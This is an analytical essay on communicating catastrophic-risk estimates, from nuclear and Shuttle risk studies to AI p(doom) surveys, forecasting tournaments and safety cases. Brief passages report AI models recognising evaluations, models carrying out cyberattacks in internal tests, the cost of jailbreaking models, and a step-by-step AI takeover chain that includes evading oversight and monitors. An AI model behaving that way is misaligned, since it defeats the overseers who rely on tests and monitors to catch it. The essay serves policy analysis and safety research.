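Lewis and colleagues called the study's method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, although one of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could establish with high confidence that meltdowns were as rare as the study suggested. They criticized the summary as "a poor description of the contents of the report". Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that nobody should have attached it to the study.

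In January 1979 the NRC responded with a policy statement, *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979), which withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. The NRC also declared the study's overall risk figure unreliable, but it supported wider use of the method and told staff to keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, instructed staff to send out the summary only with the Lewis review and the policy statement attached.

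### Why the method survived

Many people missed the distinction between the summary and the method. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, the New York Times reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study, and a senior official later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open, cooling water drained away slowly, and operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. The study had found that small leaks and human error were major sources of risk, though it had not predicted that exact sequence. Regulators at the time worried mainly about large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the study's finding.

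The ranking of dangers was more useful than the estimate of total risk, and probably more reliable. An error that understates the probability of every route to a meltdown can leave their ranking unchanged. Similarly, METR's errors affect the level of its time horizons more than their growth.

The accident was also weak evidence about the overall chance of a meltdown. One estimate in the Lewis review used 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. Over that period, the chance of at least one meltdown was about 3% if the annual risk per reactor was one in 20,000, and about 15% if it was one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range. One partial meltdown can't settle which figure was closer. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on the power industry's own reviews, argued that the study was at most too optimistic by less than a factor of four, and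 was more likely too pessimistic.

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how the method spread. German engineers used similar techniques on a German plant and got similar results. American researchers extended the method to fires, earthquakes and human error. In 1990 the NRC published a new assessment using 15 more years of data. It broadly agreed with the original but found the plants safer. In 1995 the NRC called for more use of the method in all its regulatory work, alongside older safeguards such as several independent layers of protection, which still help if the calculation is wrong.

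### The Shuttle's two failure rates

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s but began to back away from them because the numbers were so uncertain. For crewed flights, its officials preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing seven people. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked how likely people at NASA had thought such a loss was.

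The answers ran from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. As Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, pointed out, the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines varied in a similar way:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
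|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Past flights gave little support to the managers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that with great care the failure rate might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle fleet eventually flew 135 times and lost two crews, so the engineers' estimate was much closer than the managers'.

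NASA's model of the part that failed, a rubber seal in one of the boosters, was also falsely precise. Hot gas had eroded such seals on earlier flights, and engineers fitted a curve in which erosion was proportional to heat raised to the power 0.58. Feynman wrote, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted, and others were half.

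### The case for stating a number

Numerical estimates are still useful for rare disasters because they can reveal disagreements. NASA's managers and engineers could all have called the risk of a flight "low" without discovering that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. Managers who had to defend an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would also have had to explain where it came from.

Numbers also make a risk estimate easier to criticise. Lewis and colleagues observed that the control-rod method drew more anger than anything else in the Reactor Safety Study because it was "so well-defined mathematically". Disputes about the study's vaguer judgements tended to end with neither side able to prove the other wrong. Once the team had written its method down, reviewers could find the bad step and other engineers could replace it. The analysis could also show that its sponsors were wrong to expect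 confirmation of a one-in-a-million risk.

Verbal estimates are harder to correct than numerical ones because people can agree on a phrase without meaning the same thing by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Nuclear experts used "not credible" even more loosely. In Wellock's history, officials called one accident "not credible" at odds of one in 100 million, and manufacturers dismissed another when one of them put the odds at one in 400 trillion. An agreed vocabulary can narrow such gaps only if it ties the words to numbers.

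Sometimes a decision can't wait for better data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with decisions about AI, argues that rough and contested expert probabilities are then unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice. Lewis and colleagues likewise defended the use of experts' subjective probabilities in the reactor study, provided the team labelled them clearly and stated their limits. They pointed out that betting odds, which are also opinions, match the results of horse races remarkably well over time.

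But people who bet on horses see the results of thousands of races. Lewis and colleagues warned that subjective probabilities could be badly wrong where nobody has relevant experience, and asked for extra caution with any result that depended heavily on them. Their example was a reactor's main pressure vessel bursting, but the warning applies at least as strongly to p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe.

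## Probability-of-doom estimates and their use in policy

People who estimate p(doom) have no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from, but their estimates reached an audience of millions in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted an accusation that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that everyone dies because of AI in the next ten years at "greater than 10 percent", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The worry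 was that AI systems would improve themselves until they became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people.

Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% probability of doom can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". Other people take it as an urgent safety warning, because almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was already arranging a briefing for other senators.

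### What a bare figure leaves open

A p(doom) can refer to extinction or to a comparable catastrophe, so a minister needs to know which event the person giving the estimate means, and by what date. The minister also needs to know whether that person assumes that someone builds very advanced AI, and how they assume governments and companies will respond.

Suppose a researcher believes the following:

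- There is a 60% chance that someone builds AI that outperforms people at almost everything by 2050.
- Companies are as likely to rush the work as to take care over it.
- If they take care, there is a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of the AI by 2050. If they rush, the chance is 50%.
- If people lose control, there is a one-in-six chance that everyone dies by 2050 as a result.

| Question to the researcher | Answer |
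|---|---|
| If companies rush to build such AI, will people lose control of it? | 50% |
| If anyone builds it, carefully or not, will people lose control of it? | 30% |
| Will people lose control of AI by 2050? | 18% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2050? | 3% |

The 30% is the average of 10% and 50%. Multiplying it by the 60% chance that anyone builds the AI gives 18%, and a sixth of that is 3%. The researcher could truthfully tell one journalist 30% and another 3%, and readers would think the two articles quoted different experts, one alarmed and one calm.

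Real answers differ in the same ways. In a 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk, one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the respondent thought might not make the future bad. A critic of the term "p(doom)" reports meeting people who expect AI to kill nearly everyone but give a p(doom) of about zero, because they think it would keep a few thousand humans alive.

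Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most because it gives an event and a date, but "greater than 10 percent" could mean 11% or 90%. Axios presented it alongside estimates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25%). Hinton's figure is for extinction and Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", and Axios gives no date for either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates that range from Hinton's to 99.9%, and warns that many experts give no timeframe and that their definitions of doom vary. Some of the variation in these estimates therefore comes from people answering different questions.

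Readers of a p(doom) estimate most easily overlook its assumption about how people will respond to the danger. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone trusted engineers to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection mission would be a terrible mistake. Similarly, some people have a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down. A minister who took their estimate as a reason not to act would make that response less likely, and the estimate would then be too low.

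### Surveys of AI researchers

The figures that officials see most often come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, as Nolan reports, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that the cause would be people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The more specific question probably made the danger easier to imagine.

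The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered one wording of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very large numbers. A campaigner could quote the mean and an industry lobbyist the median, and both would be accurate. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, as cited in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

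Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, compares a question about when machines could do most jobs at least as well as a typical human with one about the full automation of labour. The median answers were more than 69 years apart. Any p(doom) with a deadline depends partly on when advanced AI is expected to arrive.

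Results also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on the AI Impacts question, though the organisers had changed its wording slightly and people had chosen to attend. People who think existential risk is negligible rarely take up work on it. In February 2026, 59 people who do work on it gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, with answers from 5% to 95%.

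Campaigners already use such numbers in policy proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites several as grounds for halting the race to build superintelligence. It includes estimates from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gives a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei, who gives a 10% to 25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. It also reports that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These figures are good evidence that many informed people are worried, but a government couldn't combine them into one estimate because they describe different events under different conditions.

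### Forecasters and AI specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were specialists in AI or other threats, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Survey respondents may spend a minute on a question, but these participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive.

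| Event by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds. One critic noted that the organisers had given everyone a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and suspected that the specialists had been reluctant to stray far from those forecasts.

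The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

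By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. But across all subjects the two groups were almost equally accurate, and people's accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risks. The superforecasters' misses on AI are a reason to trust their low risk estimates a little less, since anyone who expects slow progress will expect less danger this century. However, the misses don't show which group is right about what very advanced AI would do.

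The newest large panel is the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which specialists, superforecasters and the public answer repeated surveys over three years. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked panelists about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median specialist's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

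| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Stating the scenario is a big improvement on a bare figure. Two specialists who accept every number in the table could still have different overall estimates, because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. However, the table doesn't show that slowing AI down would make the world five times safer. A world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition between companies, and a policy that slowed the technology might not reduce that competition.

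The difference between the 12% from 2022 and the later 10% also does not show that specialists have become calmer, because the panels had different members and the earlier question did not specify a scenario.

In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median specialist and 35% for the public. The wide gap in the 2022 tournament was about much more extreme events.

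Even a careful organisation can misreport what it asked. *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, although the question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with similar past events, a trusted theory or a good track record. They find that forecasts of AI extinction have none of these. They add that a state must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected.

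Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

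An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied that a forecast can be useful without a clear reference class. In mid-December 2021, when published commentary disagreed widely about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the site's users put the chance at 34%. They had raised it to 70% by February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. The example supports forecasting, but those users had fresh news every day and an answer within weeks. A reader of the essay suggested another reference class, encounters between societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That class makes doom look likely, while the class of all new technologies makes it look very unlikely. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of class, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

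Even without past cases, a theory can support a probability estimate. No asteroid has destroyed civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it.

Their critics answer that a forecaster can at least write the assumptions down and test which ones matter. One reader broke an AI takeover into five steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened:

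1. Someone builds AI with general human-level ability (95%).
2. Someone builds powerful AI agents before alignment becomes easy (65%).
3. Alignment fails in some of them (20%).
4. Those agents are capable of taking over (50%).
5. No well-behaved AI stops them (15%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 0.9%. Raising the two lowest figures to 50% gives 7.7%, more than eight times as much. Another reader objected that a single chain understates the danger, because many companies will build many systems and catastrophe could happen in several ways. Although writing out the steps doesn't make the answer reliable, it lets two people with different totals see where they disagree. Here, that would be about alignment failures and the defensive value of other AI systems.

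Forecasters with no theory behind their estimates sometimes ask to be trusted because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a record can prove little about tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Telling with confidence which was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone could therefore exaggerate very small risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch in principle. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events with a true chance of 1%, about one will happen instead of the expected ten. But there is no comparable set of events for testing forecasts of AI catastrophes.

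The Metaculus employee proposed judging people by their forecasts on near-term questions about AI, and trusting them less if progress keeps surprising them. The tournament later tested something close to this and found that short-run accuracy did not predict views on extinction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the tournament also undermines their advice to prefer the forecasting experts' estimates to the AI experts' if one must choose, since the forecasting experts were no more accurate overall and did worse on AI.

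Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look for reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict freedom.

That burden matters because restrictions on AI hurt some people more than others. If a government bans the open release of AI models, the people and companies who would have used them can reasonably ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an estimate of 3% from forecasters is an adequate answer.

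Several readers replied that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement about the same risk they say nobody can estimate. The Metaculus employee asked how much they thought restrictions would increase it. Inaction also needs a justification, because it exposes people to a danger they didn't choose. Another reader asked what a government should do if a large part of the national security community put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in the coming year at 5%. Ignoring that estimate would be reckless, even though no formula produced it.

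The argument is strongest against treating any one figure as a measurement. Gold (2026) similarly complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people will take Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Officials may also interpret the numbers differently from experts. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a technology optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

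### Objections from people who take the risk seriously

Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike p(doom) estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whose p(doom) *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists as above 95%, wishes people would stop exchanging these figures. As early as 2008, he advised against turning a non-numerical hunch into a number that looks calculated. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, because their answers would show how they think the danger works.

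That question also has problems. Respondents may not know whether to imagine a treaty, a national law or a decision inside one company. Several partial measures might be enough together when none would be enough alone. "Prevent" also doesn't specify how much risk can remain, since one person might accept a policy that leaves a 10% risk and another might insist on 1%.

Other objections concern the effects of sharing forecasts. Someone who thinks the probability is 50% may lower their estimate to 30% after hearing that a famous scientist said 10%. A surveyor who then averages the two answers counts the scientist's opinion twice. A forecast can also make people less willing to act. If the head of an AI company says that rivals will probably never slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company doesn't intend to either.

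For these reasons, some safety researchers prefer conditional questions, such as how likely an AI takeover is if the leading company is three years ahead and spends that time on safety. Others prefer scenarios, describing how events might unfold and what early signs they would expect. The Metaculus employee, who defends p(doom), also thinks that much of the value of forecasting comes from identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe.

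In one example, two people discuss a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. The first puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, thinks the attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second starts at 10%, thinks the attack is 80% likely and would move only to 10.2%. The exchange is far more informative than the two starting figures. It also contains a mistake, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the first person's total. Even people who work with forecasts can make mistakes with very small numbers, but nobody could have caught this one if the first person had only called the risk "negligible".

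The best defence of p(doom) is that order-of-magnitude differences still matter. The host of a debate programme about AI risk, who asks every guest for a figure, concedes that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time. But over a third of his guests either reject the question or give a figure far below 10%, such as 0.1%. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark said above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball said below 0.1%, so the audience learned within seconds that they disagreed about more than details. The host thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. Their policy views could instead have influenced their estimates, since someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to settle on a low number.

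### When a wide range settles a decision

A policy is worth its cost when the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss, exceeds that cost:

(probability without the policy − probability with it) × loss > cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. This is roughly the world's annual economic output, and a low figure for a disaster on this scale. A government is considering two policies. Compulsory outside testing of AI models would cost $5 billion and reduce the risk by a tenth, however large it is. A long pause in AI development would cost $1 trillion, including the benefits people would miss, and halve the risk. The table uses the sceptical and concerned groups' estimates from the adversarial collaboration.

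| Policy | Cost | Benefit if the risk is 0.12% | Benefit if the risk is 20% | Risk at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | $5 billion | $12 billion | $2 trillion | 0.05% |
| Long pause | $1 trillion | $60 billion | $10 trillion | 2% |

Both groups should support testing, although their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. Further debate about p(doom) would only delay testing. They should disagree about the pause, because the 2% threshold lies between their estimates.

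A range of estimates can settle the decision only if it excludes the break-even point, regardless of how wide the range is. Estimates between 3% and 30% would all support the pause, while estimates between 1% and 3% would leave the decision open because the break-even point lies among them. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would reject even the testing, which would then be worth only $10 million.

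Some people count all the humans who might ever live when they estimate the loss from a catastrophe, which makes the loss so large that almost any policy passes, however unlikely it is to help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A minister can guard against it by checking whether the policy still passes when the loss covers only people alive today. Small probabilities still matter under this check, since no regulator would ignore a one-in-10,000 chance that a critical reactor part will fail.

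The example so far assumes that both groups agree about what share of the risk each policy would remove. In practice they may disagree, and then p(doom) can be a poor guide to which policies each should support. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 20% but expects rivals abroad to carry on during a pause, so that it would fall only to 19.5%. The pause is then worth $500 billion, half its cost. A second adviser puts the risk at 3% but thinks a pause would give researchers time to fix the main problems and bring it down to 1%. The pause is then worth $2 trillion, twice its cost, so the second adviser should support it even though the first, who is more worried, should oppose it. If restrictions would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a high p(doom) is not an argument for them.

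The estimated reduction in risk is also a guess, often a rough one, but officials can investigate some of the claims behind it. They can check whether outside testers find serious flaws that developers missed, and whether rival companies have enough chips to continue AI development during a pause.

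## Ways of reporting that keep more of the evidence

A grade, a tier or a bare probability leaves out the claims behind an estimate, so officials who receive nothing else cannot investigate those claims. Other formats keep more of the evidence, but they are harder to read, compare or enforce.

### A score for each area

A publisher can report a score for each area, with no average, so that a strong score doesn't hide a weak one. OpenAI already assigns its tiers this way. It treated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology but gave it no overall tier, and each rating calls for its own safeguards. A reader who needs a yes or no can set a minimum score for each area and require the model to meet all of them.

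A profile of separate scores doesn't give readers an overall ranking. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models, one that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses and one that is less likely to leak patients' records. The hospital has to decide which failure it fears more. If it were given an average instead, whoever chose the weights would have made that decision for it.

A profile also takes longer to read as the number of areas grows. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators for nine companies, and few ministers would read 333 separate findings. A profile doesn't improve the scores in it either. Astra's High rating for biology depends on how OpenAI counted refusals, even when it is reported separately.

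### Likelihood and confidence

A single probability can't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times might put the chance of heads at 50%, and someone who knows nothing about a new AI model might also put the chance that it is safe at 50%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments, uses two scales to deal with this.

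Its likelihood scale gives the chance that something is true or will happen:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's confidence scale runs from very low to very high and describes the support for a finding, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Apollo Research's test of Astra shows why this scale is useful alongside the IPCC's likelihood scale. At the measured rate, the IPCC would call falsified data exceptionally unlikely, but Astra recognised the test so often that confidence in applying this rate to real use should be low.

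The IPCC's scales would need changes before they could describe AI catastrophes. The lowest likelihood band is too wide, since a reactor with a one-in-20,000 yearly chance of a meltdown and one with a one-in-a-million chance would both be "exceptionally unlikely". In its 2014 synthesis report, the IPCC also treated a likelihood term as implying high or very high confidence unless it said otherwise. If AI reports followed that convention, most claims about catastrophe would get a confidence level and no probability. That would be honest, but an official couldn't use it to check whether the risk was above 2%, the level at which a pause would break even in the earlier example.

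Readers also misread the likelihood terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and said what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and varied with their views on climate change. Answers came closer to the official meanings when the sentences included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

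If people read AI reports the same way, they will overestimate a danger that a company calls "very unlikely" and underestimate a safeguard it calls "very likely" to work. Printing the probability range beside the phrase takes very little effort and reduces both errors, though it doesn't remove them.

Some officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The experiments varied whether and how a text stated the uncertainty in facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that a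 figure might be higher or lower, so a numerical range is the safer choice.

The participants in those experiments were members of the public reading about facts in the news. A minister may react differently to a wide range, especially when it comes from a company describing its own product. The experiments also measured trust rather than the quality of decisions.

### Units that people already know

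A range around a safety score of 62 helps only readers who know what 62 means. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, avoids this problem by stating the strength of a model's safeguards in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way to get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates ran from $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For cyber attacks alone, Grok's figure was $24.

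On a ten-point scale, those models might have scored 2 and 8, and readers could not have told from the scores that one cost at least 240 times as much to break as the other. An official can also compare a dollar figure with what an attacker can afford. Almost anyone can afford $58, while $14,000 would deter many individuals but not an organised gang.

Familiar units can mislead readers, who bring assumptions about them, as they do with the hours in METR's time horizons. Someone could take FAR.AI's dollars for a market price, or conclude that a model that costs $14,000 to break is safe. FAR.AI warns against both readings. Its figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit, because it found no reliable method of breaking them. The figures also cover only the cost of getting the answers, and a cheap answer from a weak model may do less harm than an expensive one from a strong model.

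### Safety cases and Risk Reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike the formats above, it explains why people should believe the system is safe enough to use. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

Suppose a tax office wants AI agents to repair its software. The main claim of its safety case might be that the agents won't corrupt taxpayers' records. Three narrower claims could support it:

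- The agents can't reach the live records.
- If they find a way in, a monitor will stop them.
- If the monitor fails, staff can restore the records from a backup within a day.

Each of these claims needs evidence, such as the results of a test break-in or a practice restoration. The case must also list its assumptions, such as the assumption that no engineer will give an agent an administrator's password. A sceptical reader can then look for weak steps. If the same password opens the records, switches off the monitor and deletes the backups, one careless engineer could defeat all three protections.

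Anthropic's Risk Reports closely resemble safety cases. The company introduced them in Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it gave up fixed safety levels for future models. Under that version, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months covering all its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. For each danger, it must explain how the harm could happen, what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. According to Williams and Freund, no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

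Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described. Outsiders might otherwise never hear of them. The August 2026 report disclosed that filters against bioweapons questions had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Outsiders could not have known this from the label "ASL-3", which is supposed to include such filters.

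One of the main claims in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* for August 2026 is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden faults in their goals that affect their behavior in a wide range of situations. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, in which it calls two possibilities "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

The four arguments are modest and only partly independent, so together they make a weaker case than four independent arguments would. Much of the case depends on the earlier claim that the models probably can't evade Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If they can, the fact that nobody has caught them doing something terrible is much weaker evidence, and several of the arguments weaken at once. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations. A reader who works through the report can therefore find out what the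 conclusion depends on, which they couldn't learn from a tier.

Most people will never read the 186-page August report. SiliconANGLE reported that it raised the risk level to "low" and that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had disclosed in June that three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Many decision-makers will see only the one-word rating, even when a long argument supports it, but an adviser can go back and check the argument.

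OpenAI has also moved toward safety cases. On September 28, 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI systems become complex in new ways as their capabilities grow. By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

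### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the British government, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

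Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who ran the aircraft do most of the writing. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers.

AI companies have an even stronger incentive to start by assuming a system is safe, since its release may depend on that conclusion. A long document can look thorough and still leave the important hazard unresolved. AI companies have no equivalent of 30 years of safe flights to make them complacent, but they also lack the record of past failures that aircraft engineers can learn from.

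Arguments are also hard to compare. Two companies can divide up the risks differently and use different tests, yet both conclude that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Enforcement is harder too, because a weak safety case can still meet a requirement to produce one.

Britain's offshore oil regulator makes safety cases enforceable by deciding whether to accept each one, and an operator may not run a platform without an accepted case. The operator's argument can be long, but the regulator's decision is a clear yes or no. This works only if the regulator employs people who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Under Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether the company's own risk assessment was adequate.

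### Reviewers who can see the evidence

An outside reviewer can do the reading that a minister can't. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could contribute to a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic considered this risk very low. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate.

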